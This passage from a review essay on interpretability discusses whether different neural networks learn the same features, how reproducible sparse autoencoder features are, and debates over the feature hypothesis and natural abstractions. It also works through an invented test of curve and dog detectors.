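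Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. But joint training also favors features that fit all three models, even if none of the models uses them in that form, and a comparison with random directions can't rule out that the shared concepts arose this way. Training a joint autoencoder on three untrained networks would be a stricter baseline, since Chen and Bonner found that even untrained networks share some dimensions.

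### Different features from the same network

The low overlap may also be partly due to the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

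Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Features without a match could still have a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

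Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses. Since the network never changed, the missing matches here come from the autoencoders. Anyone who compares two networks therefore needs to know how many features two autoencoders share when they are trained on the same network. Suppose autoencoders for two different networks share 30% of their features, while two autoencoders for the same network share 42%. The networks then reach about 71% of the agreement expected if they were identical.

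Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of autoencoder, the proportion of features shared with the 500-million-token version was 2% after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed the activations almost as well, so accurate reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

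Some features remain unstable even with more training data. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, about 8% were still unstable. In an older type of autoencoder, 81% of the features were stable, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately.

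The unstable features mattered much less to GPT-2's predictions than the stable ones. They also lay in much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders often learned the same information and divided it up differently. The rotated discs are a simple example. The two learners have the same information, but one learner's directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of only 0.6 with their best partners in the other, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so the learners share no features by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

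Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across runs, but automatically generated descriptions of them could still score well. Recurrence across runs is therefore better evidence for including a feature in a catalogue than a convincing description.

A feature found in one network may have no match in a second because the autoencoder had too little data, because it chose different directions within the same subspace, or because the second network lacks the feature. A linear probe can help distinguish the last case from the first two. If a probe reads the feature out of the second network accurately, the network contains the information and the autoencoder failed to isolate it. If the probe also fails, the network is more likely to lack the feature.

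### Whether networks consist of features

The search for a catalogue of features assumes that networks have a definite set of them. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, questions this in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts the weak form of the feature hypothesis, that networks represent many properties as directions in their activations. He doubts the strong form, that such directions can explain everything a network does.

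One reason is that a system can behave as if it had an aim without representing that aim anywhere. For example, a chess program that searches many continuations may tend to bring its queen out early, although nothing in it stands for that aim. Smith calls this tacit representation and credits the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He also sees a regress in the view that a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, because one can then ask how the feature understands the concept. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

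If the strong form were true, large enough autoencoders should converge on one set of features, but Smith knew of no evidence that they do. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) now offer some evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Their theory assumes that each activation pattern is the sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. They prove that, if features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the patterns exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a single input. For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement could save space in the dictionary by using one word for both. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words instead of one, the combined word and "no pavement".

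According to the theory, small autoencoders should find the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature autoencoder had matches in each of five larger ones, the largest with 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. Principal components of the same collections matched in at most 15% of cases, and typically about 1%.

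These results make a definite set of features more plausible, at least for the models tested, but they do not refute Smith, because they concern how a model represents texts rather than whether features can explain all of its computations. They also don't show that different networks share features, because Peng and colleagues varied the texts used to train the autoencoders, not those used to train the models. If Smith is right, a catalogue could still list features such as curve detectors, but two networks might also share an aim that is not in the catalogue.

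### Familiar or alien concepts in advanced systems

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, expects advanced systems to use many of our concepts. He gives the example of a gas, whose molecules collide so chaotically that after a short time only its energy, volume and number of particles help predict its behavior. This is a fact about the gas, so it should hold for people, aliens and superintelligent machines. Huh and colleagues' arguments from tasks and capacity support the same expectation.

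Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that it would be surprising if language models came to think like people. He reasoned that predicting everything people write is a different and harder task than being a person, and that training differs from natural selection. Human concepts were harder to read out of the deeper layers of Lomasov and colleagues' chess transformer, which gives this view some support.

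Wentworth's argument is convincing for a gas, where chaos destroys almost all other information, but it is much less clear that anything similar singles out concepts like dogs or promises. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect unfamiliar ways of thinking, but not a lack of familiar concepts. A model that predicts human text well must represent much of what people write about, so advanced systems trained on our data will probably have many of our concepts. However, they may not use those concepts to make decisions, and safety depends mainly on which concepts they do use for that.

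### Testing a curve detector and a dog detector

To test whether a feature is universal, researchers must first decide what counts as a network having it. A curve detector should respond to curves of many sizes but not to straight lines or corners. A dog detector should respond to unfamiliar breeds but not to wolves, cats or fur coats. The test pictures should include such near misses.

Researchers can then train several networks, varying only the images, the task or the architecture. For each network, they train several sparse autoencoders and keep the features that recur. They score the best candidate by the proportion of new pictures it classifies correctly, when half the pictures show the thing in question.

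Doing the same with an untrained network gives the null baseline. It can be well above 50%, because the researchers pick the best of many features and because random weights already favour some layouts, as Baek and colleagues found with faces. In this invented example, the baseline is 0.70 for curves and 0.60 for dogs, and the correction is the one from Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 models:

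| Network | Curves, score | Curves, corrected | Dogs, score | Dogs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network that names objects in photographs | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Same, but without dogs in the photographs | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Same, but with blurred photographs | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Same, but names scenes instead of objects | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
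| Same, but a transformer | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

With these results, the curve detector would depend on sharp outlines but not on dogs or on the choice between the two tasks. The dog detector would depend on both dogs and the task. The network that never saw a dog still scores 0.30, perhaps because its features for other animals help a little. Researchers should try a linear probe before concluding that a network with a low score lacks the feature. If the score is high, they should remove the feature from the activations and check whether this harms the network's performance on tasks that depend on the feature more than removing a random direction does.

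For curves, the published evidence fits most of this pattern. Curve detectors appear in convolutional networks and transformers, and Thasarathan and colleagues found a shared curve feature in models trained in three different ways. The effect of blurring is less certain because Ingrosso and Goldt used artificial images and did not look for curves. Networks with these architectures will probably develop curve detectors if they learn from sharp photographs and their task depends on shape.

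The evidence for dogs is weaker. Thasarathan and colleagues' three models share a feature for dog faces, but the joint autoencoder learned from ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog. Olah's comparison of networks trained on places and on objects does not separate the effect of the images from that of the task. The evidence supports the narrower claim that networks will probably develop dog detectors if they learn from photographs with many dogs and their task rewards telling dogs from other things. That would justify listing dogs in a catalogue for such networks, but not expecting the same feature in a network trained on satellite or cell images.
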